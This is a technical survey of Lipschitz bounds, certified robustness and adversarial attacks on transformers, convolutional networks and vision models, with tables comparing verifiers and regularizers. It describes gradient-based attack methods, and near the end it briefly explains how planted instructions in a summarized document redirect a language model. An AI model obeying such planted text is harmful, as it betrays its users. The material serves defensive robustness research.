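It remains unclear how strict such control should be. *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) proposes holding every matrix at an RMS norm of exactly 1 throughout training, which is the strictest cap that Newhouse and colleagues tried on internet text. *MuonGS* (2026) removes the part of each update that points along the weights but lets the norm grow, at most in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. In models with up to 1 billion parameters, this looser approach gave better predictions over long training runs than MuonH, a version of Muon that keeps the norm fixed.

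## Can Lipschitz bounds certify a transformer's robustness?

A robustness certificate needs a limit on how much the scores can change anywhere within a given distance of the input. The slope at the input isn't enough, as the tanh example showed, and the same can be true of attention. If a token x attends only to two fixed tokens at 10 and −10, with query, key and value weights of 1, its output is 10 tanh(10x). The slope of this function is below one millionth at x = 1 but 100 at x = 0.

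*Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) analyses gradients in a variant of attention that subtracts one set of attention weights from another. It describes its results as local and not as guarantees. It describes the analyses of Kim and colleagues and of Dasoulas and colleagues the same way, but both also prove bounds that hold for all inputs.

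A valid bound can still be too large to be useful. With a margin of 2, the certified radius is 0.14 if the bound is 10, but practically zero if the bound is 10²⁶⁴, as it is for Newhouse and colleagues' language model. For an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, 0.14 is about 36/255. Within that radius, an attacker can change one colour value by 36 steps, or all 3,072 values of a small CIFAR-10 photograph by about 0.65 of a step each.

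The Lipschitz bound and the margin rule must also use the same norms. Suppose a bound of 10 measures the change in 1,000 class scores by its root mean square. The Euclidean length of the change is √1,000 times larger, so the bound in the margin rule must be about 316, and the certified radius shrinks by the same factor.

The usual measure of success is certified accuracy, which Brau and colleagues define as the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and certifies at a chosen radius. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a classifier that answers "cat" for every image has a certified accuracy of about 10% at any radius, so figures below 10% mean very little.

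### Transformers with a known constant

The most direct approach is to build a transformer with a known Lipschitz constant. Xu and colleagues did this for text with their orthogonal attention layers. For three-layer models, *Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention* (2023) reports a certified radius of 1.733 on Yelp reviews and 0.979 on SST film reviews. An earlier certification method reached 0.061 on Yelp and 0.110 on SST.

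These radii measure distances between word vectors, whose scale is a design choice. Doubling every vector and halving the first weight matrices doubles the radius without changing any prediction. The radii also don't show how many reviews the models classified correctly.

Gupta and Verma (2023), in *CertViT*, start from pretrained vision transformers. They object that earlier methods train from scratch and handle fewer than 6 million parameters, while vision transformers have between 5 and 660 million. They lower the pretrained network's Lipschitz bound and claim certified accuracy for the resulting network. Shrinking the weight matrices isn't enough to justify this claim, because the slope of dot-product attention also grows with the size of the tokens. A sound certificate must also bound the size of the tokens throughout the neighbourhood around the input.

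### Bounding attention around one input

Havens, Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention*, keep ordinary attention and bound how far its output can move from its value at a given input as the input varies within a neighbourhood. A robustness certificate requires only this bound, whereas a Lipschitz bound must cover every pair of points in the neighbourhood and can therefore be much looser. For example, the function 0.01 sin(1000x) has slopes of up to 10, so a Lipschitz bound allows it to change by 1 when x moves from 0 to 0.1, but it never moves more than 0.01 from its value at 0.

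For one head with a residual connection, write W for the product of the value and output matrices. If the input changes from X to X′ and the attention weights from P to P′, the output changes by

(X′ − X) + P(X′ − X)W + (P′ − P)X′W.

The first two terms are linear in the change of the input, because P is the known weight matrix at the original input. The worst case of their combined effect is therefore exactly the largest singular value of a matrix, which power iteration can find. It is important to bound the two terms together, because separate bounds would ignore any cancellation between the residual connection and attention.

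The last term is the change in the attention weights times the values. For any input change of length at most ε, the values (the changed input multiplied by W) have spectral norm at most ‖XW‖ + ε‖W‖. Havens and colleagues use 1 as the softmax's Lipschitz constant, so the weights can change no more than the scores do. The scores change by one part proportional to ε and another proportional to ε². Since the softmax's exact constant is ½, this term could be half as large.

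For a single attention layer and a radius of 0.1, the bound on the output change was 0.294. A gradient search found an actual change of 0.286, so the bound is nearly exact. The neighbourhood Lipschitz bound from *SpecFormer* (2024) allowed a change of 197, about 670 times the first bound. Its formula contains the factor N(N + 1) for N tokens, which is 4,160 for 64 tokens. It also multiplies the norms of the weight matrices without using the attention weights at the actual input.

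Havens and colleagues certify a whole network by making all the other layers 1-Lipschitz and using the limit on how much one layer's output can change as the radius for the next. The radius can then grow quickly even when each layer's bound is accurate. If every attention layer amplified a change as much as the one above, a radius of 0.1 would become about 2.5 after three layers and 22 after five. To keep its prediction, the classifier would need a margin of 3.6 after three layers and 31 after five.

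### Passing bounds through a network

Verifiers are programs that try to prove that a trained network is robust. Most replace a single input with a set of possible inputs and calculate the possible results one operation at a time. The crudest version keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each number. CROWN, a widely used method, instead keeps two linear functions of the input, one below the true value and one above it. According to Havens and colleagues, Shi and colleagues (2020) adapted CROWN to attention, and Bonaert and colleagues (2021) adapted zonotopes, which describe a set as a centre plus shared sources of variation. Wei and colleagues (2023) then contributed convex bounds on the softmax.

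These verifiers don't use a Lipschitz constant, but they require a lot of computation. Havens and colleagues compared their own bound with α,β-CROWN, a stronger descendant of CROWN, on small vision transformers with 128 features per token. The table shows certified accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| Layers | Method | Radius 0.02 | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.1 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
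| 3 | Havens and colleagues | 29.1% | 16.0% | 3.0% | 0.055 |
| 3 | α,β-CROWN | 41.2% | 14.1% | failed | 6.7 |
| 4 | Havens and colleagues | 28.9% | 11.9% | 0.8% | 0.077 |
| 4 | α,β-CROWN | 42.9% | failed | failed | 13.3 |
| 5 | Havens and colleagues | 27.6% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 0.094 |
| 5 | α,β-CROWN | 44.7% | failed | failed | 20.4 |

The failures came from numerical overflow, and with six or more layers α,β-CROWN ran out of memory. At the smallest radius, α,β-CROWN certified more images than the fast bound but took over 100 times as long. Each method certified some images that the other could not. Running the fast bound first and α,β-CROWN only on the remaining images raised the certified accuracy of a three-layer model at radius 0.05 from 14% to 20%, and took less time than α,β-CROWN alone.

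At radius 0.1, though, every certified accuracy in the table is below that of the classifier that always predicts "cat". The tabulated models were trained under Lipschitz control, so an ordinary vision transformer would probably do worse.

Text is also harder to certify because an attacker can insert or delete words as well as replace them. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) presents ARC-Tran, a verifier for decoder-only transformers. Earlier verifiers either required the text to keep its length or worked only on recurrent networks. ARC-Tran handles changes in length by tracking how the remaining words' positions shift.

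### Why is attention hard to bound?

Attention multiplies quantities that depend on the same input, and a verifier that bounds them separately can combine values that never occur together. Suppose a query attends to a fixed token with score 0 and value 0, and to another token with score x and value 1 − x, where x lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The attention weight on the second token can reach 0.62 and its value can reach 1.5, so multiplying the separate bounds gives an upper bound of 0.93 on the output. The actual maximum is 0.57, because the weight peaks at x = 0.5 while the value peaks at x = −0.5.

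Linear bounds capture some of this dependence, but they can't match a product exactly, and every attention score is a sum of many products. If x and y both range from −1 to 1, a plane that bounds xy from above must have a height of at least 1 at the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Its height at the centre is the average of those two heights, so it is also at least 1, although xy is 0 there.

The softmax often gets the blame for the difficulty of certifying attention. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, argues that the query-key product is the real cause, and proves it for a single attention head. When the values are fixed and each score can vary freely within its own range, sorting the tokens by value is enough to find the worst case. When the query is fixed and the other tokens vary, the exact worst case is still easy to compute. The head's output is a sum of exponentiated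 scores times values, divided by the sum of the exponentiated scores. It can therefore reach a level λ exactly when

Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)(hⱼ − λ) ≥ 0

for some allowed input, where sⱼ is token j's score and hⱼ its value in the direction of interest. Each token appears in only one term, so a program can maximize the terms one at a time and then adjust λ until the total is zero. In the example above, this gives 0.57.

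When the query varies too, the terms no longer separate, because every score depends on it. If each entry of the tokens can vary within its own range, finding the worst case is NP-hard even with two tokens and fixed values. Ataei shows this by encoding a known hard problem, max-cut, in an attention score. The problem is to split the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. If the score can vary by an amount between 1.12 and 2, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an answer within 0.5% of the output's range, unless P = NP.

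These hardness proofs depend on each entry having its own range. When two tokens vary within balls centred on the origin and the values are fixed, the highest score is a spectral norm times the two radii, so the worst case is easy to find. For balls with more keys or varying values, how hard it is to find the worst case is an open question. The hardness results therefore don't rule out efficient Euclidean certificates of the kind Havens and colleagues compute.

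Ataei also proposes a certificate that represents products of attention weights and token changes as separate variables, linked by constraints to the original quantities. Its error shrinks with the square of the radius. Halving the radius roughly halves how far the output can move but cuts the error to about a quarter, so the error becomes negligible relative to that movement as the radius shrinks. Verifiers that treat one operation at a time can lose accuracy at second order in the radius because they add up separate worst cases. For example, if one operation contributes xy and another −xy, each with a maximum of 1, their sum is always zero, but adding the maxima gives a bound of 2.

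On all 144 attention heads of the smallest GPT-2, Ataei's certificate was tighter than CROWN and an improved version called α-CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. The test changed the normalized tokens entering one head at a time and left out amplification by normalization and other layers, so it doesn't certify GPT-2 as a whole.

When a verifier fails to prove robustness, the network may be fragile or the verifier too weak. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) separates the two cases by constructing networks and inputs already known to be robust, so any failure to certify them is due to the verifier. One construction uses linear attention, which has no softmax, and gives one token in each row at least ρ times the combined weight of the others. With ρ = 99, the other tokens have at most 1% of the weight, so each output stays close to the dominant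 token's value. This limits how far the output can drift, so robustness can be proved by hand if the margin is large enough.

### Vision models that drop attention

Some recent models keep much of a vision transformer's layout but replace attention with a fixed exchange of features between neighbouring image patches. *LipShiFT* (2025) adapts one of these designs, ShiftViT, and certifies it at a radius of 36/255. The paper explains this choice by identifying large inputs and high-dimensional attention modules as training bottlenecks that lead to poor results. It also reports that training for a large margin under a Lipschitz bound strongly restricts the weights, which makes such models harder to train.

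Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) designed *LipNeXt* to scale like a transformer, but avoided attention because it "lacks straightforward Lipschitz control". Each block multiplies the features of every patch by an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of the features one patch to the side, up or down, and multiplies by the transpose of the first matrix. It then applies another orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of some entries. Orthogonal matrices and shifts preserve all distances, and taking absolute values never increases them, so each block is 1-Lipschitz. The product rule also gives a much tighter bound here than in an ordinary network.

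Unlike attention weights, a shift is the same for every input, so the model never multiplies one patch by another. Hu and colleagues also prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it shifts the image by a fixed amount, with or without a change of sign.

Keeping large matrices orthogonal during training used to be slow. LipNeXt updates each matrix by multiplying it by another orthogonal matrix close to the identity. When the learning rate is small, a few terms of a series approximate this second matrix well. A full correction after each pass through the data removes the accumulated error. This allowed Hu and colleagues to train models with up to 2 billion parameters.

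| Dataset | Parameters | Radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | 512 million | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | 36/255 | 57.4% | 44.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 36/255 | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

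The two ImageNet rows are for separate models, each trained for its own radius. At radius 1, the best earlier model in the comparison, a convolutional network, reached 14.2%. At radius 36/255, LipNeXt's advantage is small. BRONet, a convolutional model with 86 million parameters, reached 40.7% using generated training images, which LipNeXt did not use on ImageNet.

The models kept improving as they grew larger, which earlier Lipschitz-certified networks had largely failed to do. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Obtaining a guarantee still sacrifices a lot of ordinary accuracy, since even the 2-billion-parameter model trained for the smaller radius misclassifies 43% of unaltered ImageNet images.

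### Do transformers match convolutional models?

In October 2026, Brau and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. The published figures for deterministic certificates of networks with attention largely support this claim. Havens and colleagues' small transformers had a certified accuracy of at most 3% at radius 0.1. Convolutional networks exceed 70% on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, which is larger if both radii use the same pixel scale. LipNeXt isn't a counterexample because it has no attention, and Ataei's newer certificates cover only single heads.

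Furuya and colleagues give a more favourable impression, describing a substantial body of work, especially in vision, that uses Lipschitz control to certify transformers. But of their three examples, LipShiFT replaces attention, and Xu and colleagues' work is on text. The third, *CertViT*, would be an exception to the survey's judgement if its bound on attention holds over the whole neighbourhood.

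This judgement doesn't apply to randomized smoothing, which needs no Lipschitz bound on the network. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies them, takes a majority vote, and derives a certified radius from the size of the majority. Havens and colleagues cite two uses of it on networks with dot-product attention. The method requires many runs of the model for each input, and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

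A related method certifies images against an attacker who can change anything inside a small patch. It classifies many copies of the image, each with most of the picture removed, and a patch can affect only the copies that show part of it. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, 2022) found that vision transformers had up to 13% higher certified robustness on ImageNet than convolutional networks of similar size. Attention is an advantage here because a transformer can leave out the tokens of the removed regions.

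Other methods add the noise inside the network. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) adapts PixelDP, a method based on differential privacy, to self-attention. The method still needs a bound on the sensitivity of the layers before the noise, so unbounded attention in those layers remains an obstacle. For changes measured by Euclidean distance, Gaussian noise was a better choice than Laplace noise, which needed about 1.47 times the standard deviation for the same privacy parameters.

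## Does lowering sensitivity make transformers harder to attack?

A certificate proves that no small change to an input can alter the prediction, while an attack searches for a change that does. A better attack might succeed where one has failed, so accuracy under attack is an upper limit on a model's true robustness, and certified accuracy is a lower limit. Attacks can still show whether a less sensitive transformer is harder to fool, even when certificates are too weak to be useful.

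The tests below mostly use three attacks:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image once and moves every colour value by the full allowed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of this kind and brings the image back within the allowed distance after each one.
- AutoAttack runs several different attacks, including one that uses no gradients, and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail.

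The attacker's budget usually limits how much each colour value can change. A budget of 2/255 allows every value to change by up to two steps out of 255 at once. For a CIFAR image, which has 3,072 values, the largest allowed change has a Euclidean length of about 0.43, three times the radius of 36/255 that is common in certification.

### Penalizing large singular values

*SpecFormer* trains a vision transformer with an extra term in the loss,

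λ Σ [σ(W_Q)² + σ(W_K)² + σ(W_V)²],

where σ is the spectral norm, the sum covers all heads and layers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. One round of power iteration per training step is enough to estimate the norms. Training takes about 1.5 times as long as without the penalty, compared with 2.5 times for L2 attention.

The penalty does not cap the norms, and it can fall without the model becoming less sensitive. For example, halving W_V and doubling the output matrix leaves the attention layer's output unchanged but cuts the penalty's W_V term to a quarter.

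The table shows accuracy for ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, before and after adding the penalty. Imagenette is an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | No attack | PGD, two steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.0% → 96.5% | 31.9% → 52.9% | 9.1% → 10.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.2% → 85.7% | 14.1% → 27.5% | 5.9% → 6.6% |
| Imagenette | 98.4% → 99.8% | 52.6% → 58.4% | 11.6% → 20.0% |

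On CIFAR-10, the penalty raises accuracy by 21 percentage points against two-step PGD but by only 1.3 against AutoAttack. *SpecFormer* omits AutoAttack results for smaller models trained without adversarial examples because accuracy was zero in most cases.

The same experiments included three designs from earlier in this report: L2 attention, LipschitzNorm and LipsFormer. Each was less accurate under AutoAttack than the ordinary transformer in all nine combinations of three larger models and three datasets, partly because it classified fewer images correctly before the attack. On CIFAR-10 with ViT-B, AutoAttack left 9.9% of LipsFormer's correct classifications unchanged, almost the same as the ordinary model's 9.8%. Each design was also trained with the recipe from its own paper, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attention formula, but it provides no evidence that a Lipschitz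 attention layer makes a network harder to attack.

### Penalizing the softmax's sensitivity

Yudin and colleagues instead penalize the attention weights, using their bound on the softmax Jacobian. Their regularizer, JaSMin, has two versions. The first takes the largest value of p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂) among the rows of each head, where p₁ and p₂ are a row's two largest weights, and adds up the logarithms of these values over all heads and layers. This pushes the row's largest weight towards 0 or 1. If the value is at most 0.09, for example, that weight must be below 0.1 or above 0.9.

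The second version divides this value by pₖ(1 − pₖ + pₖ₊₁), the same expression for the k-th largest weight, before taking the logarithm. This favours rows that spread their attention evenly over more than k tokens. Since the k-th largest weight can't exceed 1/k, a ratio of at most r keeps the norm of the softmax Jacobian at or below r/k. This version doesn't directly suit masked attention, because the first few tokens have fewer than k weights.

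Yudin and colleagues compared both methods on ViT-B, starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, they ran PGD for four steps and AutoAttack for ten, and averaged the results over three training runs.

| Training on CIFAR-100 | No attack | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.05% | 27.47% | 13.11% | 2.10% |
| SpecFormer, all three matrices | 90.06% | 28.08% | 12.61% | 3.05% |
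| JaSMin, first version | 88.83% | 32.58% | 18.90% | 3.62% |
| JaSMin, second version, k = 10 | 91.08% | 30.29% | 15.47% | 2.45% |

Out of 10,000 test images, the first version of JaSMin classifies about 150 more correctly under AutoAttack and about 220 fewer correctly without an attack. The second version does not reduce accuracy without an attack, but it classifies only about 35 more images correctly under AutoAttack.

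On Imagenette, accuracy under AutoAttack was 6.86% with ordinary training, 7.31% with SpecFormer and 11.95% with JaSMin at k = 70. However, JaSMin at k = 70 lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 98.00% to 96.37% and accuracy under FGSM at 2/255 from 70.12% to 66.34%. With k = 30, accuracy was 97.07% on unattacked images and 10.62% under AutoAttack.

JaSMin doesn't always outperform SpecFormer. On CIFAR-10, the best setting of each method raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 2.13% to 4.38%, but SpecFormer kept higher accuracy on unattacked images (97.72%, compared with 96.71%). A stronger penalty doesn't always help. On CIFAR-100 with k = 30, raising λ from 0.001 to 0.01 lowered accuracy under PGD at 2/255 from 30.1% to 26.9%, about the same as ordinary training.

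The SpecFormer penalty also helped much less here than in its original tests, where it raised CIFAR-100 accuracy under two-step PGD by 13 points. Here it added only 0.6 points under four-step PGD at the same budget. The original baseline was weaker, with 78% accuracy on unattacked images instead of 91%, and the penalty raised that accuracy too. Some of the original gain may therefore have come from better training rather than lower sensitivity.

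To check whether the penalties reduce sensitivity, Yudin and colleagues estimated the spectral norm of the whole model's Jacobian at every CIFAR-100 test image, leaving out the first layer, which turns image patches into tokens. They plot the distributions and describe JaSMin's reduction as considerable. SpecFormer barely changed the average, possibly because the other weights compensated for the smaller query, key and value matrices.

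### Are the gains real?

A gradient-based attack can miss a small harmful change because the gradients are uninformative. This is a particular concern with the first version of JaSMin, which rewards attention rows in which one token has nearly all the weight. The softmax is almost flat there, so the attacker gets little information about how to redirect attention. Yet if two tokens have weights of 0.99 and 0.01, their scores differ by about 4.6, and closing that gap would make the weights equal.

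Stronger attacks can reveal this problem. At the same budget of 2/255, the first version of JaSMin kept 32.58% accuracy under four-step PGD but only 3.62% under AutoAttack, so PGD missed a successful attack on at least 29% of all test images. The ordinarily trained model's accuracy fell similarly, from 27.47% to 2.10%, so short PGD runs overstate the robustness of both models. JaSMin's advantage shrinks from 5.1 points under PGD to 1.5 under AutoAttack.

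AutoAttack includes an attack that doesn't use gradients, so hidden gradients are less likely to explain the remaining 1.5-point gap. But the test used only ten steps, whereas AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks normally take 100, so a full run might narrow the gap further. Attacks transferred from another model would also be a useful check.

A smaller Jacobian norm also doesn't necessarily make a model more robust, because slopes and margins can shrink together without changing any decision, as in the rescaling example. Yudin and colleagues measured the slopes but not the margins, so it is unclear how much of the reduction in slope was offset by smaller margins.

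The spectral norm they measured also doesn't match the attacks. It describes the effect of changes of a given Euclidean length, while the attacks limit the change in each colour value. Suppose the gap between two scores has a gradient of Euclidean length 1 with respect to a CIFAR image. An attack that can change each colour value by up to 2/255 can change the gap by about 0.008 if the gradient is concentrated in one value, but by about 0.43 if it is spread evenly over all 3,072. A penalty could therefore halve the spectral norm and still leave the model just as vulnerable, if it also spread the gradient over more colour values.

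### Adversarial training works much better

Adversarial training attacks the training images at each step and teaches the model to classify the altered versions correctly. In *SpecFormer*'s experiments, an adversarially trained ViT-B without any Lipschitz penalty kept 30.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under 20-step PGD at 8/255. The first version of JaSMin kept 18.9% under a much easier attack, with four steps and a budget of 4/255. Any change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the adversarially trained model would probably have kept at least 30% at 4/255.

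This robustness comes with a far larger loss of ordinary accuracy. The adversarially trained model classified 61.2% of unaltered CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 78.2% for its normally trained counterpart and 88.8% for the JaSMin model. On ImageNet, an adversarially trained ViT-B had 60.8% ordinary accuracy and 32.4% under 100-step PGD. These 2024 results are baselines from a paper proposing another method, so they don't show the best that adversarial training can achieve.

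Adding the SpecFormer penalty to adversarial training changes little on average. Across seven models and three datasets, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack in 14 of 21 cases, with an average change of 0.6 points. For ViT-B, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 48.8% on CIFAR-10 but fell from 26.1% to 22.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 64.4% to 62.0% on Imagenette. Some of these figures are hard to interpret because AutoAttack is normally a stronger attack than PGD, yet an adversarially trained ViT-S, a smaller model than ViT-B, had 46.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and 35.5% under PGD. The two attacks may have used different settings.

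Yudin and colleagues tested JaSMin only with standard training, so its effect on an adversarially trained model is unknown.

### A clearer result for feed-forward networks

Newhouse and colleagues attacked two small feed-forward networks trained on CIFAR-10, so their experiment doesn't test transformers. One network was trained with the Muon optimizer and a spectral soft cap, and had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2. The other was trained with AdamW and weight decay, and had a bound of 7,618.8. Both classified about 45% of unaltered images correctly.

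On 2,000 test images, the network with the smaller bound lost accuracy more slowly as the Euclidean length of the attack increased. Its average probability for the correct class started lower but declined gradually, while the other network's dropped sharply. Rescaling the scores could explain the lower starting probability, but not the higher accuracy under attack. The networks also used different optimizers, so the smaller bound may not be the only cause.

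The bound of 15.2 uses root-mean-square sizes. For 3,072 inputs and 10 class scores, it corresponds to a Euclidean bound of about 0.87, which would certify a radius of 0.82 for a margin of 1. The other network's bound would certify a radius of only 0.0016 for the same margin. Unlike any of the transformer experiments above, the attack test compares a network that has a meaningful guarantee with one that has almost none.

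### Overconfidence and calibration

A classifier is overconfident if it assigns high probabilities to wrong answers. If it is well calibrated, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Ye, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization*, argue that limiting a transformer's Lipschitz constant can reduce overconfidence. Ordinary training encourages large scores, because once an image is classified correctly, multiplying all its scores by a number above 1 lowers the loss without changing the prediction. A Lipschitz bound on each block should limit this growth.

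LRFormer computes attention scores from negative squared distances, as L2 attention does. It divides them by the combined size of the queries times the length of the longest token, then multiplies by an adjustable number α. A small α loses information, while a large one weakens control over the Lipschitz constant. LRFormer can also reduce confidence with an optional output layer based on a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions become less certain far from its training data.

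Ye and colleagues trained LRFormer on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and also tested it on images from outside the training set, such as photographs of house numbers. They report better accuracy, calibration and uncertainty estimates than other methods that run the model only once per image. These tests didn't include adversarial attacks, so the better calibration isn't evidence of adversarial robustness.

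A small Lipschitz constant also doesn't prevent high confidence far from the training data. A classifier with scores x and −x has a small constant, but its confidence approaches 100% as x grows. Ye and colleagues therefore also want to limit how much the network can shrink distances between images, so that the Gaussian process layer can distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

The Lipschitz bound given for a full LRFormer layer is incomplete because it accounts for changes in the attention weights but not in the values. If all tokens are equal and change together, the attention weights stay the same, but the output changes with the values. The reported improvement may still be real, but this bound doesn't explain it.

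### Are vision transformers more robust than convolutional networks?

Early comparisons, from around 2021, suggested that attention might make vision models more robust. According to *SpecFormer*, one study found that vision transformers pretrained on enough data were at least as robust as convolutional networks to many kinds of disturbance. Other studies linked their robustness to being less sensitive to high-frequency changes, such as fine pixel noise.

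Differences in training explain much of the gap in robustness between transformers and convolutional networks. Transformers were usually trained with newer recipes, and convolutional networks trained the same way could match their robustness to adversarial attacks. Transformers were less robust than convolutional networks to later attacks that targeted attention directly. One of these attacks alters an image patch to draw every query's attention to a single token, which is close to the pattern behind the √n growth in attention's Lipschitz constant.

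Neither convolutional networks nor transformers are more robust in every setting. Convolutional networks have much stronger Lipschitz certificates, while Salman's patch certificates are stronger for transformers. Transformer design also affects robustness under adversarial training. In a comparison that *SpecFormer* cites, XCiT, which computes attention between feature channels instead of between tokens, was the most robust of three variants.

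## What do these results say about language models, whose inputs are tokens?

Lipschitz bounds are most informative when the input vectors change only slightly. But a language model looks up a fixed vector, called an embedding, for each token, so even the smallest edit to a text replaces one vector with another from a finite list.

These vectors can be far apart. Two vectors of length 15.5, the average in one of the BERT models above, are about 22 apart if they are at right angles. The earlier classifier had a margin of 2 and a Lipschitz constant of 10, which gave a certified radius of 0.14. To certify a swap over a distance of 22 with the same margin, its Lipschitz constant would have to be 0.064.

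A bound is more useful for swaps between words with nearby embeddings, and it can cover several such swaps at once. If ten words each change to a neighbour 0.04 away, the sequence moves by √10 × 0.04, or about 0.13, which is within the radius of 0.14. But words with opposite meanings can also have nearby embeddings, because they appear in similar sentences, and swapping those words should change the model's answer.

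A Lipschitz bound on a language model's scores doesn't carry over to the text it generates. The model writes one token at a time and feeds each choice back in as input. If the two best candidates for the next token have scores of 5.00 and 4.99, a tiny change in the scores can reverse their order, and everything written afterwards may differ.

### Added and deleted text

The Frobenius distance is defined only for sequences of equal length. Padding the shorter one doesn't help much, because inserting a word at the start of a 100-token review shifts every later word by one place. If each row then changes by about 22, the distance between the two sequences is about 220. Even replacing a single word can change the length, since language models split rare words into several tokens.

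The Wasserstein distance is better suited to added text, because adding one token to 99 others changes only 1% of the distribution. However, this distance ignores word order unless the vectors include positions, in which case an insertion changes the position of every later token. The bounds that cover all lengths are also far too large to be useful for trained models.

Alokhina and Li (2025), in *From Small to Large*, prove a different kind of bound for inputs of varying size. It applies to point clouds and graphs whose tokens are independent samples from one underlying shape. The transformer's output approaches a limit as the number of samples grows. A sentence added to a prompt is not another random sample from the same source, so this result doesn't cover it.

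Adversarial instructions usually work by adding text. For example, a document that a model is summarizing may contain an instruction to do something else. In a model with masked attention, text added at the end leaves the vectors of all earlier tokens unchanged, but the model predicts the next token from the last one, which is now part of the added text. A guarantee that added text never changes the output would be useless, because users add text to change the output. The model has to follow some instructions and ignore others, and a limit on sensitivity doesn't distinguish between them.

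### Training against synonym swaps

*ART* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) applies sensitivity limits to the case that suits them best, in which an attacker replaces words with others whose embeddings lie within a fixed distance of the originals. It tracks the minimum and maximum of the scores, weights and values to compute an upper limit, over a range of inputs, on the partial derivative of each entry of an attention layer's output with respect to each entry of its input. The change in an output entry is at most the sum of its limits, each multiplied by the size of the corresponding input change.

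ART adds the sum of all these limits to the training loss. Bouri and colleagues tested it on BERT-base with two tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative (IMDB) and deciding whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI). Three automated attacks altered individual words in 1,000 test examples per task. The table shows accuracy.

| Training and task | No attack | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
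|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, IMDB | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| ART, IMDB | 91.9% | 85.3% | 72.9% | 78.3% |
| Ordinary, QNLI | 90.6% | 5.8% | 3.5% | 10.9% |
| ART, QNLI | 90.7% | 64.5% | 43.4% | 42.3% |

These gains are much larger than those of the image regularizers in the previous section, and ART takes hardly any longer to train than the ordinary model. ART's lead is small on IMDB under TextFooler, where the best competing method reached 84.4%, but on QNLI the best competitor reached only 27.6%.

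Some of the figures need checking, though. When Bouri and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty on IMDB, accuracy without an attack was above 99% at every setting except one, where it was 91.85%, which matches their main result. No other method in their comparison exceeded 93.5%, so the two sets of figures may come from different test data.

On images, ART raised the accuracy of a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 from 45.6% to 51.2% under FGSM and from 22.4% to 48.3% under two-step PGD, both with a budget of 8/255. Accuracy without an attack fell from 87.1% to 85.1%. Bouri and colleagues expect ART to help less against PGD, because it limits only local sensitivity, but here it helped far more. On CIFAR-100, the same model was slightly more accurate under PGD than under FGSM, which is normally the weaker attack. Uninformative gradients could explain this, but the tests didn't include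 AutoAttack or another attack that avoids gradients.

The certified radii reported for ART are unproven because their formula limits how far the winning score can fall but not how far another score can rise. Suppose two classes have scores of 1 and 10x, and the input is x = 0. The winning score never changes, so the formula gives an infinite radius, yet the other class wins once x exceeds 0.1. The computation also uses an approximation instead of the proven sensitivity limits. A separate claim, that the largest limit on any single derivative is a Lipschitz constant, omits a sum over input entries. For a function that adds 100 inputs, it would give a constant of 1, although raising every input by 1 raises the output by 100.

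### How much can one symbol change the output?

There is also research on how changing whole symbols affects a transformer's output as the text gets longer. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that changing one input symbol changes the output by at most a constant divided by the sequence length. The output is the vector at the last position, which holds a fixed end symbol. The result assumes softmax attention, Lipschitz activation functions, bounded token vectors and a fixed set of weights.

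The proof tracks the change through the layers. It uses the earlier result that if scores lie between −B and B, no token receives more than e^(2B)/n of the attention in any row.

1. In the first layer, the output at the changed position can change by a fixed amount, because the residual connection passes the change on directly. Every other position gives the changed token a weight of order 1/n, so its output changes by order 1/n.
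2. In the next layer, each position averages over one token that has changed a lot but has a weight of order 1/n, and over many tokens that have each changed by order 1/n. Their weights add up to at most 1, so the average again changes by order 1/n. Shifts in the attention weights have the same order.

The same step repeats at every layer. The constant grows with depth but doesn't depend on n.

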